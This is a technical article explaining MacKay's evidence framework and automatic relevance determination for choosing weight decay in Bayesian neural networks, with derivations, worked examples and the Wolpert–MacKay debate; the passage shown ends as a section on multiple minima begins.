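# Automatic relevance determination and the evidence framework: setting weight decay in Bayesian neural networks to limit overfitting

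## Overfitting, weight decay and their reading as probabilities

The evidence framework is a statistical method for choosing how strongly to limit the size of a neural network's weights during training. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them until the formula's outputs come close to a set of known answers. A network with enough weights can fit the random errors in those answers as well as the pattern behind them. This is called overfitting, and it makes predictions on new cases worse. The common remedy is weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose strength has to be chosen. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, showed how to use probability theory to choose it from the training data alone. Automatic relevance determination (ARD), a later extension, gives the weights from each input their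 own penalty, so that the weights from useless inputs shrink towards zero.

### How a small network fits noise

The networks in the founding papers are tiny by present standards. A typical one has a single hidden layer:

$$h_j=\tanh\Big(\sum_l w_{jl}\,x_l+b_j\Big),\qquad y=\sum_j v_j h_j+c$$

The inputs $x_l$ feed into the hidden units $h_j$. With one input, each hidden unit produces an S-shaped curve, and the output $y$ is a weighted sum of those curves. The weights $w_{jl}$ set each curve's steepness, the biases $b_j$ set its position, and the weights $v_j$ set its height.

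Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, used a toy problem of this kind, with 30 noisy points around the curve $0.5+0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ and a network with four hidden units. The network's 13 weights and biases are too few to fit all 30 points exactly, but it can still overfit. A hidden unit with large incoming weights produces nearly a step, and two such steps side by side make a narrow bump. If noise has pushed three neighbouring points upward, training can put a bump over them, which lowers the error on the 30 points but worsens the prediction for a new point in the same place.

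A low training error is therefore a poor guide to a network's quality. For the 1991 conference paper *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem and plotted each network's error on the training set against its error on fresh data. The networks that fit the training set most closely did not do best on the fresh data.

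### The penalty and its constant

Weight decay changes what training minimises. Instead of the error alone, the objective is

$$M(\mathbf w)=\beta E_D+\alpha E_W,\qquad E_D=\tfrac12\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y(x_n;\mathbf w)-t_n\big)^2,\qquad E_W=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i^2$$

where $t_n$ is the target for the $n$th of $N$ training examples and $\mathbf w$ collects all $k$ weights and biases. The weight-decay constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other constant, $\beta$, sets how much the errors count. The name comes from what the penalty does in gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\alpha$ before adding the correction from the data, so a weight that the data do not hold up decays towards zero. Small incoming weights keep each tanh unit near the middle of its S, where it is almost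 a straight line, and the network's output stays smooth.

The effect of the constant $\alpha$ is easiest to see in a model simpler than a network. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* fitted 37 noisy points with a weighted sum of 60 fixed bumps, so the model had more weights than data points. The curve was too flat to follow the points at $\alpha=6000$, swung wildly to fit the noise at a tiny value of $\alpha$, and followed the data without bending to fit every point at $\alpha=2.5$.

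Minimising training error cannot find that middle value. Let $\mathbf w_1$ and $\mathbf w_2$ be the weights that minimise $M$ under two constants, $\alpha_1<\alpha_2$. Under $\alpha_1$, $\mathbf w_1$ gives a value of $M$ no higher than $\mathbf w_2$ does, and under $\alpha_2$ the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities gives $E_W(\mathbf w_2)\le E_W(\mathbf w_1)$, so a heavier penalty never gives larger weights. Substituting this into the first inequality gives $E_D(\mathbf w_1)\le E_D(\mathbf w_2)$. Training error therefore never rises as $\alpha$ falls, and choosing $\alpha$ to minimise it leads to $\alpha=0$. Minimising $M$ itself over $\alpha$ also leads to $\alpha=0$, because $E_W$ is never negative.

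Large language models also overfit when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on held-out text than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the best weight decay for the two largest was 3.2, about thirty times the customary value. (Their optimiser applies the decay somewhat differently, so these numbers are not values of $\alpha$.) In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a coefficient that measures the damage from repeated data fell with each increase in weight decay from 0.1 to 3.0, but the stronger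 settings also raised the loss on a single pass through the data.

### Choosing the constant with held-out data

The standard way to choose $\alpha$ is to hold out some of the data as a validation set, train a network at each of several values, and keep the value that gives the lowest validation error. When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. One splits the data into, for example, ten parts, trains ten times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the left-out parts. Each candidate value then requires ten training runs.

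MacKay granted that, with unlimited resources, one could simply compare networks on unseen data. But data in the validation set do not help to fit the weights, and a small validation set gives a noisy answer. In the 37-point example, MacKay drew two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, and looked for the $\alpha$ with the lowest error on each. The two values were further apart than the ends of the Bayesian calculation's uncertainty range for $\alpha$, 1.3 to 5.0.

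A full grid search with $m$ candidate values for each of $d$ constants takes $m^d$ runs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calculates that a grid of 60 runs over six constants leaves about two values for each. With 60 random settings, the search tries 60 different values of every constant. Random search improves on a grid when only a few of the constants matter, but it helps less when a model has dozens of constants, many of which matter a little. In *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, MacKay set 28 constants at once in networks that forecast a building's energy use. A grid with just two values for each would need some 268 million runs.

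Some later methods follow the gradient of the validation error instead of searching. This removes the repeated runs but, according to Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, needs a large validation set to work well. For adapting an already trained network to a new task, earlier work had used grid searches of more than 88 hours. Harvey and colleagues learned the constants during training, with no validation set, in under three hours and with comparable accuracy. They used a lower bound on the evidence rather than the evidence itself, and gave the data extra weight because the plain bound led to severe underfitting. Their result clearly shows a saving in time, but it is weaker support for using the evidence itself to set the constants.

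### The same objective as a set of probabilities

The Bayesian approach starts by reading $M$ as the negative logarithm of a probability. Suppose that each target equals the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$. The probability of the training targets $D$, given the weights, is then

$$P(D\mid\mathbf w,\beta)=\Big(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\Big)^{N/2}e^{-\beta E_D}$$

This is the likelihood when viewed as a function of the weights, and it is largest for the weights with the smallest squared error. The constant $\beta$ is now the noise precision, so setting $\beta=100$ means assuming that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

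Weight decay comes from a second assumption, about the weights before any data arrive. Give each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$:

$$P(\mathbf w\mid\alpha)=\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\Big)^{k/2}e^{-\alpha E_W}$$

This is the prior. With $\alpha=1$ it makes weights of around one in size ordinary; with $\alpha=100$ a weight of 0.5 is already five standard deviations out. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the product so that it adds up to one, which gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights in the light of the data:

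$$P(\mathbf w\mid D,\alpha,\beta)=\frac{P(D\mid\mathbf w,\beta)\,P(\mathbf w\mid\alpha)}{P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)}\;\propto\;e^{-M(\mathbf w)}$$

The posterior is highest where $M$ is lowest, so ordinary training with weight decay is a search for the most probable set of weights. In a real network, however, the posterior usually has many local peaks, and training stops at one of them.

So far this only changes the vocabulary, and MacKay conceded that "This interpretation adds little new at this stage." But it makes two assumptions explicit. Using squared error corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise, under which very large errors are extremely rare, so a few faulty measurements can pull the whole fit towards them. Using a single $\alpha$ assumes that every weight in the network has the same typical size. Either assumption can be false. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay treated each prior as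 a hypothesis about the world rather than a personal opinion that must be right at the start, so one may try several and use the data to choose between them.

### The evidence

The quantity that decides is the denominator in Bayes' theorem. When one is fitting weights it is only a scaling factor, and most people ignore it. Written out, it is

$$P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)=\int P(D\mid\mathbf w,\beta)\,P(\mathbf w\mid\alpha)\,d\mathbf w$$

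This is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all settings of the weights in proportion to their prior probability. It depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not on any particular weights.

An example with one weight and one data point shows why the average behaves differently from the best fit. The model is $t=w+\text{noise}$ with $\beta=1$, and the observation is $t=3$. The trained weight is $3/(1+\alpha)$, and the evidence is the density at 3 of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1+1/\alpha$.

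| $\alpha$ | Trained weight | Squared training error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 8.8 | 0.005 |
| 1/8 | 2.67 | 0.11 | 0.081 |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | almost 0 | 0.004 |

The training error keeps improving down the table, while the evidence rises and then falls. At $\alpha=100$ the prior holds the weight so close to zero that an observation of 3 is very unlikely. At $\alpha=0.0001$ the prior spreads the weight over a range of hundreds, and hardly any of that range lies near 3. The factor by which this lowers the evidence is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

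Choosing the $\alpha$ with the highest evidence still fits $\alpha$ to the data. But in Bishop's toy problem this means fitting only one number, or two with $\beta$, while the integral averages over the 13 weights. This is the main reason to expect less overfitting, and it becomes weaker as the number of fitted constants grows.

The integral is easy for one weight, but for a network it has as many dimensions as there are weights, so the practical method relies on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at the trained weights. The Hessian describes how sharply $M$ curves upward in each direction away from the minimum. In a direction where $M$ curves steeply, a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse or the penalty much larger, so the data and the prior together determine the weights precisely. In a direction where $M$ is nearly flat, many settings are about as good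 as the trained one. In the one-weight example, the second derivative is $\beta+\alpha$, where $\beta$ comes from the data and $\alpha$ from the prior, and the posterior variance is its inverse.

### Where the framework came from

Stephen Gull and John Skilling developed the framework for image reconstruction before it was used in neural networks. The task there is to recover a sharp picture from a blurred and noisy one, and a constant like $\alpha$ sets the balance between matching the measurements and keeping the picture plausible. MacKay, who credits the framework to them, writes that for years nobody in the field used the Bayesian choice of $\alpha$. When Gull did, the pictures were poor, which showed that the prior was poor, and the search for better priors produced the methods that became the state of the art. Had Gull tuned $\alpha$ for the best-looking result, the bad prior might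 have stayed in use.

MacKay applied the method to neural networks in his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, which he defended in December 1991, and in his papers of 1991 and 1992. Lampinen and Vehtari (2001), in *Bayesian approach for neural networks*, also name Buntine and Weigend (1991) and Radford Neal (1992) as pioneers. Neal, at the University of Toronto, drew random samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of approximating it by a Gaussian, as MacKay did. He describes this method in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1996). ARD came out of work by MacKay and Neal, and it can be run with either method.

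With this method, a practitioner no longer picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by hand and, with ARD, no longer has to decide beforehand which inputs to leave out. According to the abstract of the thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), the method can also be used to choose between network architectures, choose the type of weight decay and decide when to stop pruning a network. The practitioner still has to supply the candidate networks, specify the shape of the noise and decide which weights share a constant. In the energy competition, however, MacKay found the evidence of whole networks hard to compute reliably, so he ranked them by validation error and still used the evidence framework to set the 28 constants inside each one.

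## Setting one weight-decay constant by maximising the evidence

### The Occam factor

The Occam factor, which lowered the evidence at small $\alpha$ in the one-weight example, is in the simplest case the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. Take a model with a single weight that, before the data arrive, may lie anywhere in a range of width $\Delta_0$ with equal probability. Suppose that afterwards only the values in a narrower range of width $\Delta$ still fit. The likelihood is near its best value in a fraction $\Delta/\Delta_0$ of the prior range and close to zero in the rest, so its average over that range is

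$$\text{evidence}\approx\text{best-fit likelihood}\times\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}$$

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay describes the model as a set of equivalent submodels, of which only one survives once the data arrive. If the prior allows a parameter a range of 100 and the data narrow it to 1, there were 100 submodels and the Occam factor is 1/100. A weight that must be finely tuned to fit the data therefore reduces the model's evidence by a larger factor than a weight that can take almost any value.

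With a Gaussian prior, the Occam factor is the product of two terms. The first is the ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the prior one, which is $\sqrt{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ in the one-weight example. The second is $e^{-\alpha w^2/2}$, which penalises a trained weight for being away from zero, where the prior density is highest. Multiplying across each row of the table gives the evidence exactly.

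| $\alpha$ | Likelihood at trained weight | Width ratio | Distance penalty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| 1/8 | 0.377 | 0.333 | 0.641 | 0.081 |
| 0.0001 | 0.399 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.004 |

Going from $\alpha=1/8$ to $\alpha=0.0001$ improves the likelihood by 6 per cent and cuts the width ratio by a factor of 33.

The Occam factor depends on more than the number of weights. When MacKay fitted the 37 noisy points with polynomials, the log evidence peaked at 38 terms and declined gently as he added more. When he used evenly spaced bumps of fixed width instead, the log evidence changed little beyond about 50 bumps. Packing such bumps more closely hardly changes the curves they can produce, so the extra weights carry no penalty.

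### The evidence for many weights

With $k$ weights, the evidence is the integral of $e^{-M}$ multiplied by the scaling factors of the noise distribution and the prior:

$$P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)=\Big(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\Big)^{N/2}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\Big)^{k/2}\int e^{-M(\mathbf w)}\,d\mathbf w$$

At the trained weights $\mathbf w^*$ the slope of $M$ is zero, so close to them $M$ is a constant plus a quadratic term whose coefficients come from the Hessian $\mathbf A$:

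$$M(\mathbf w)\approx M(\mathbf w^*)+\tfrac12(\mathbf w-\mathbf w^*)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf A\,(\mathbf w-\mathbf w^*)$$

This replaces the posterior by a Gaussian, which is the Laplace approximation. The integral of a Gaussian has a standard form, $e^{-M(\mathbf w^*)}(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det\mathbf A)^{-1/2}$. Substituting it and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)=-M(\mathbf w^*)-\tfrac12\ln\det\mathbf A+\tfrac k2\ln\alpha+\tfrac N2\ln\beta-\tfrac N2\ln 2\pi$$

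The determinant of $\mathbf A$ is the product of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of $M$ along $k$ perpendicular directions. The posterior's width in each direction is one over the square root of the curvature, and the prior's width is $1/\sqrt\alpha$ in every direction. The terms $-\tfrac12\ln\det\mathbf A+\tfrac k2\ln\alpha$ are therefore the logarithm of the ratio of posterior volume to prior volume. This ratio is the counterpart of $\Delta/\Delta_0$. The distance penalty is the term $\alpha E_W$ in $M$.

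The formula is exact for a model that is linear in its weights, such as a weighted sum of fixed bumps with Gaussian noise, because $M$ is then quadratic. For a neural network it is an approximation. The formula is still used outside neural networks. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (Lovick, Yallup and Handley, 2026) applies it to a supernova model with up to 25,600 unknown quantities to average over, and reports that it becomes less accurate when the posterior is skewed, has heavy tails or has several peaks.

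A popular shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), skips the Hessian and subtracts $\tfrac12\ln N$ from the log evidence for every weight. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, compared BIC with the exact evidence for linear regressions in which only $r$ combinations of the $k$ coefficients affect the data. BIC over-penalised the model by $\tfrac12(k-r)\ln N$, apart from a constant. With six coefficients, one effective combination and 400 data points, that is about 15 in log evidence, or a factor of three million in the evidence. The full formula avoids this error because, in a direction that the data do not constrain, the eigenvalue of $\mathbf A$ is $\alpha$, so the direction contributes $-\tfrac12\ln\alpha+\tfrac12\ln\alpha=0$.

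### The effective number of parameters

To find the peak of the evidence, one differentiates the formula with respect to $\alpha$. The trained weights shift as $\alpha$ changes, but $M$ is flat at its minimum, so to first order the shift does not alter $M$, and the derivative of $M(\mathbf w^*)$ is simply $E_W$. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $\beta E_D$, the part of the curvature that comes from the data. The eigenvalues of $\mathbf A$ are then $\lambda_a+\alpha$, and

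$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\ln P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)=-E_W-\frac12\sum_{a=1}^k\frac1{\lambda_a+\alpha}+\frac{k}{2\alpha}$$

Setting this to zero and multiplying by $2\alpha$ gives $2\alpha E_W=\gamma$, where

$$\gamma=k-\alpha\,\mathrm{trace}(\mathbf A^{-1})=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\alpha}$$

This is the effective number of parameters. With $\alpha=1$, a direction with $\lambda_a=100$ adds 0.99 to the sum, and one with $\lambda_a=0.01$ adds 0.01. In a linear model, the same fraction gives the amount of shrinkage: weight decay multiplies the unpenalised best-fit value in each direction by $\lambda_a/(\lambda_a+\alpha)$. (In a network the $\lambda_a$ also move a little as $\alpha$ changes, and the derivation ignores this.)

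The derivative with respect to $\beta$ works in the same way and gives $2\beta E_D=N-\gamma$. The two conditions at the peak are thus

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{2E_W},\qquad\beta=\frac{N-\gamma}{2E_D}$$

Both formulas estimate a variance. Since $2E_W$ is the sum of the squared weights, $1/\alpha$ is that sum divided by $\gamma$. The weights that the data do not determine are near zero because of the penalty. They add almost nothing to the sum, so dividing by $k$ would wrongly count them as evidence that weights are small.

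The evidence method estimates the noise variance by dividing the sum of squared errors by $N-\gamma$, because each weight direction that the data determine also fits about one data point's worth of noise. If Bishop's toy network, with 30 data points and 13 weights, had $\gamma=8$, the method would divide by 22. Dividing by 30 would ignore the noise that the network has fitted, and dividing by 17 would assume that all 13 weights had fitted noise. MacKay compares this to the two standard-deviation buttons on a calculator, one of which divides by $N$ and the other by $N-1$ because fitting the mean uses one degree of freedom.

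### The training loop

Neither condition gives its constant directly, because $\gamma$, $E_W$ and $E_D$ all depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In practice one repeats four steps:

1. Choose starting values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and train the network to minimise $M$.
2. Compute the Hessian at the trained weights, and $\gamma$ from it.
3. Replace $\alpha$ by $\gamma/2E_W$ and $\beta$ by $(N-\gamma)/2E_D$.
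4. Continue training from the current weights, and go back to step 2 until the constants settle.

In the one-weight example, where $\beta$ is known, the trained weight is $3/(1+\alpha)$ and $\gamma$ is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so step 3 replaces $\alpha$ with $(1+\alpha)/9$. Starting from $\alpha=1$, successive updates give 0.222, 0.136, 0.126 and 0.125, the value at which the evidence peaks in the table.

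Because one can compute the gradient of the evidence, MacKay notes, the same approach can adjust many constants at once.

In a linear model the loop takes very little computation, because the data's eigenvalues never change and one matrix decomposition serves for every round. *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (Tew, Boley and Schmidt, 2023) tests a similar method on ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Apart from a weak prior on the constant, the method amounts to replacing $\alpha$ by $k/(2E_W+\mathrm{trace}\,\mathbf A^{-1})$, which settles at the same value as MacKay's update. On standard public data sets it was typically about ten times faster than leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from all the others, and its estimates were as good or better. It was more accurate mainly with sparse inputs, where only a few data points carry information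 about each weight and leaving one out removes much of that information.

### Why one cannot maximise over the weights and the constant together

It would be simpler to treat $\alpha$ as one more number to train and to maximise the product of likelihood and prior over $\mathbf w$ and $\alpha$ at once. The logarithm of that product, leaving out terms without $\mathbf w$ or $\alpha$, is

$$-\beta E_D-\alpha E_W+\tfrac k2\ln\alpha$$

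If every weight is zero, the penalty term is zero and the error term is finite, but $\tfrac k2\ln\alpha$ grows without limit as $\alpha$ rises. Maximisation therefore favours infinite weight decay and a network that ignores its data. The noise precision $\beta$ causes a similar problem. If a network can pass through every training point, $E_D$ is zero there and $\tfrac N2\ln\beta$ grows without limit as $\beta$ rises.

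A more respectable alternative is to remove $\alpha$ by averaging over it first and to maximise over the weights afterwards. With a flat prior on $\ln\alpha$, averaging over all values of $\alpha$ turns the Gaussian prior on the weights into one proportional to $(\sum_i w_i^2)^{-k/2}$. Its slope at any $\mathbf w$ is the slope of ordinary weight decay with an effective constant

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{k}{2E_W}$$

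This condition differs from the evidence method's only in using $k$ instead of $\gamma$. If a network has 1,000 weights and the data determine 100, the constant comes out ten times too large for the current weights. Further training then shrinks the weights, which raises the constant again. The averaged prior still has an infinite spike at $\mathbf w=0$, so averaging over $\alpha$ first does not remove the false optimum.

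The spike matters little for predictions, because it has almost no volume. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, illustrates this with a Gaussian of unit variance in 1,000 dimensions. Its density is about $10^{217}$ times higher at the centre than at a distance of 31.6, yet 90 per cent of the probability lies in a shell of that radius, 2.8 thick. Averaging over $\alpha$ mixes Gaussians of different widths, and the narrowest dominates the density at the centre even if it contains little of the probability. In 1,000 dimensions, narrowing a Gaussian by 1 per cent raises its central density by a factor of about 20,000.

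### The widget example

MacKay's *Hyperparameters* gives an example small enough to check by hand. Someone measures one property of each of four widgets, with noise of standard deviation 1, and gets 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The true values come from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance $1/\alpha$. Each true value acts as a weight with one data point, and every $\lambda_a$ equals 1.

Under this model each measurement has variance $1+1/\alpha$. The four squared measurements average 9.04, so the evidence is highest when $1/\alpha=8.04$, or $\alpha=0.124$. Multiplying each measurement by $1/(1+\alpha)$ gives estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5, each with an error bar of 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 3.56. Averaging over $\alpha$ before maximising gives $\alpha_{\text{eff}}=0.145$ and nearly the same estimates.

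Now suppose there are four more widgets that nobody has measured. We learn nothing about the first four from them. Each new widget has $\lambda_a=0$, so it adds nothing to $\gamma$ or to the sum of squares, and the evidence method's answer stays the same. In the other method, however, $k$ doubles. MacKay used a prior that confines the standard deviation $1/\sqrt\alpha$ to between 0.1 and 10, which keeps the otherwise infinite spike finite.

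| | Evidence method | Averaging over $\alpha$, then maximising |
|---|---|---|
| Four widgets: constant | 0.124 | 0.145 |
| Four widgets: estimates | ±2.8, ±2.5 | ±2.8, ±2.4 |
| Eight widgets: constant | 0.124 | 79.2 |
| Eight widgets: estimates for the measured four | ±2.8, ±2.5 | ±0.040, ±0.035 |
| Eight widgets: error bars for the measured four | 0.9 | 0.11 |

A measurement of 3.2 with a noise level of 1 has shrunk to an estimate of 0.04, and the error bar of 0.11 makes this wrong answer look precise. A search that began with large weights might instead stop at a second peak, where $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ is about 0.49 and the larger estimates are ±2.1. The density at this peak is about two thousand times lower, and the irrelevant widgets still shift the estimates.

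The same problem arises when a neural network has many weights that the data do not determine. Deleting those weights is like going from the eight-widget case to the four-widget case, and should not change the right penalty for the remaining weights.

Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't help in choosing $\alpha$ here. If we leave out one widget's measurement, none of the remaining data bear on that widget individually, so the prediction is zero for every $\alpha$. As Tew and colleagues point out for problems of this form, the leave-one-out score is then also the same for every $\alpha$. Maximising the evidence does better because it treats all the widgets as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's width.

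### The dispute over optimising or integrating

MacKay credits the method of averaging over $\alpha$ first to Buntine and Weigend's *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, a 1991 paper on approximate Bayesian methods for choosing penalties, pruning weights and estimating errors. The strongest attack on the evidence method came two years later, in Wolpert's *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*. Wolpert starts from the point, which is hard to dispute, that probability theory requires one to average over $\alpha$ if it is unknown. For the usual neural-network prior, one can do that integral exactly in one line of algebra. The resulting formula holds for every data set, while the evidence method has to find $\alpha$ again for each one.

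Wolpert then showed that when the noise level is known and all values of $\alpha$ are equally likely, the most probable weights are all zero. Wolpert called this a silly answer and blamed MacKay's flat prior on $\alpha$, whose integral is infinite. But zero is the correct maximum under those assumptions, so the evidence method's non-zero weights were "in toto approximation error". Cutting the prior off at some large $\alpha$ hardly helps, because the peak stays very close to zero.

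MacKay accepts the calculation but rejects the use of the maximum. Averaging over $\alpha$ is exact, but the maximum of the averaged density, with a Gaussian fitted around it, is a poor summary of where the probability lies. The evidence method averages over the many weights and maximises over only one or two constants, so it accounts for volume in the space of weights, where volume matters most. The widget example strongly supports this argument, because the correct answer is obvious and maximising the averaged density fails to find it.

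Part of the disagreement is about which weights to examine. Wolpert showed that the approximation can hold only if $k/2E_W$ lies within the peak of the evidence for every set of weights with appreciable posterior density. At the trained weights, $k/2E_W$ exceeds the chosen $\alpha$ by the factor $k/\gamma$, so this condition fails whenever the data leave most weights undetermined. But the trained weights are unusually small. MacKay showed that the average of $2E_W$ over samples from the Gaussian posterior is exactly $k/\alpha$. Typical samples are therefore consistent with the chosen $\alpha$, even though the most probable set of weights is not.

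Two of Wolpert's other objections stand. The first is that the data cannot choose the prior. The modeller fixes the full prior, a mixture over all values of $\alpha$, before seeing any data, and the evidence method only approximates the effect of that mixture. MacKay had acknowledged this in *Bayesian Interpolation*. The second objection concerns testing. In the 37-point example, the test error hardly changed over about three orders of magnitude around $\alpha=2.5$, so its low value there did little to show that maximising the evidence had given the right constant. The same flatness means that fixing $\alpha$ did no harm in that example. When the evidence failed to track test error in the first network experiments, MacKay changed the model while looking at the test set. Wolpert asked why anyone prepared to do that should not simply choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation.

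### How much error comes from fixing the constant

The positive half of MacKay's case is a theorem about linear models. Near its peak, the evidence is roughly a Gaussian function of $\ln\alpha$, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\ln\alpha}\approx\sqrt{2/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=50$ this is 0.2, so the data determine $\alpha$ to within about 20 per cent. With $\gamma=3$ it is 0.8, so $\alpha$ is uncertain by a factor of a little over two either way. If the evidence has a single sharp peak and $\gamma$ is large, fixing $\alpha$ at the peak changes the mean and spread of almost any prediction by only a small fraction of that prediction's standard deviation, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt\gamma$. MacKay judged that a $\gamma$ of about 3 is often enough, since many predictions hardly change when $\alpha$ moves by a factor of two or three.

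The theorem has one exception, the overall size of the fitted weights, for which the evidence method's error bars are too narrow. Changing $\alpha$ scales the weights up or down together, so uncertainty about $\alpha$ is mostly uncertainty about their overall size. MacKay corrects this by adding $2/\gamma$ times the prediction's squared sensitivity to $\ln\alpha$ to the variance of each prediction.

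In the four-widget example, where $\gamma=3.56$, one standard deviation either way takes $\alpha$ from 0.06 to 0.26. Over that range, the estimate for the first widget falls from 3.0 to 2.5, a small change compared with its error bar of 0.94. The correction raises that error bar to 0.97, and raises the one along the direction of overall size from 0.94 to 1.04. The prediction for an unmeasured widget is just the prior, whose standard deviation falls from 4.1 to 1.9 over the same range of $\alpha$. A $\gamma$ of 3 or 4 is therefore enough for quantities that the data inform, but too little for quantities that depend mainly on the prior.

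Wolpert and Strauss (1995) pursued Wolpert's objection in *What Bayes Has to Say About the Evidence Procedure*, deriving lower bounds, often large, on the gap between the evidence method's answer and the full Bayesian answer for many quantities. These bounds mean the approximation can't be treated as safe by default, though they don't refute MacKay's theorem, which covers predictions from linear models with a large $\gamma$ and not the density at particular weights. In the later journal version, *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*, MacKay (1999) still concluded that averaging first and then maximising causes significant bias, and that the evidence framework causes negligible predictive error "under straightforward conditions".

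Statisticians still argue about the general practice, which they call empirical Bayes or type-II maximum likelihood. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, object that it uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to compute the posterior, and then ignores the uncertainty in that choice. They say the resulting intervals are too narrow, especially when few groups of data inform the constant. They favour I. J. Good's view that the method is a useful approximation to full averaging when the evidence is sharply peaked but can be badly off otherwise, which is close to MacKay's condition on $\gamma$. They also argue that computation is now so fast that the shortcut is seldom worth taking. They recommend keeping $\alpha$ uncertain throughout, as Neal did by sampling it, which does not mean returning to the maximum that Wolpert calculated.

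Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, proved for a broad class of models that, as data accumulate, the constant chosen by maximising the evidence approaches the value that gives the true weights the highest prior density. For a Gaussian prior with a single constant $\alpha$, that value is $k$ divided by the sum of the squared true weights. When the value is finite, the posterior under the chosen constant approaches the posterior under the ideal one faster than it approaches the Gaussian shape of standard large-sample theory. Maximising the evidence is therefore a sensible way to choose $\alpha$ within a given family of priors, but the result does not show that the family itself is a good one.

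### When the evidence has no peak

If the observation in the one-weight example is 0.5 instead of 3, the evidence is the density at 0.5 of a Gaussian with variance $1+1/\alpha$. Because 0.5 is smaller than the noise level, this density is highest when the variance is as small as possible, so the evidence keeps rising as $\alpha\to\infty$. The update rule replaces $\alpha$ by $4(1+\alpha)$. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 36, 148 and so on, and the weight goes to zero.

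For the widgets, the evidence peaks at a finite $\alpha$ only if the average squared measurement exceeds the noise variance. If the true values were all zero, four measurements would fail that condition 59 per cent of the time, and an infinite $\alpha$ would be the right answer. Rizzelli and colleagues prove the corresponding large-sample result, that the estimated prior variance converges to zero when the true weights are zero. But evidence maximisation can also remove a nonzero weight that is hard to distinguish from noise. If a single weight has a true value of 1 and is measured once with noise of standard deviation 1, the observation falls between −1 and 1 in 48 per cent of cases, and evidence maximisation then removes the weight.

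The evidence has a long tail at large $\alpha$, so MacKay gives $\ln\alpha$ a prior with upper and lower limits and checks how high the upper limit must be before the tail affects the result. In many problems the tail holds so little probability that it would matter only if the limit were absurdly high. If the tail matters, or $\gamma$ is too small, MacKay recommends keeping $\alpha$ as an explicit variable and averaging over it last, after the weights.

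The evidence can also have two peaks as a function of $\alpha$. This can happen when the measurements that should respond most strongly to the weights are small and those that should barely respond are large. One peak is at a large $\alpha$, which explains the small readings but requires extraordinary noise to explain the large ones, and the other is at a small $\alpha$, which explains the large readings but treats the small ones as a coincidence. MacKay regarded such a conflict as a sign that the model was wrong, and conjectured that it does not arise when the data are reasonably probable under the chosen $\alpha$.

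Tew and colleagues have since proved a guarantee of this kind for ridge regression. For example, with $N = 400$ data points and a table of input values $\mathbf X$ for which the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X/N$ is 1, the posterior has at most one peak at which the prior variance of the weights exceeds about one hundredth of the noise variance. The theorem does not rule out another peak at a smaller variance, so Tew and colleagues advise starting the search from a large prior variance, which means a small $\alpha$.

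## Computing the evidence for a neural network

For a neural network, the evidence formula is an approximation. The objective $M$ has many minima, its Hessian may be too large to store, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Each of these problems requires its own approximation, and some of these approximations introduce far more error into the value of the evidence than into the choice of $\alpha$.

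### Many minima

Training the same network from several random starting points usually leads to different minima, each corresponding to its own peak in the posterior. The full evidence sums the contributions of all the peaks. Nobody can find them all, so MacKay evaluated the formula around one trained solution at a time, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each.

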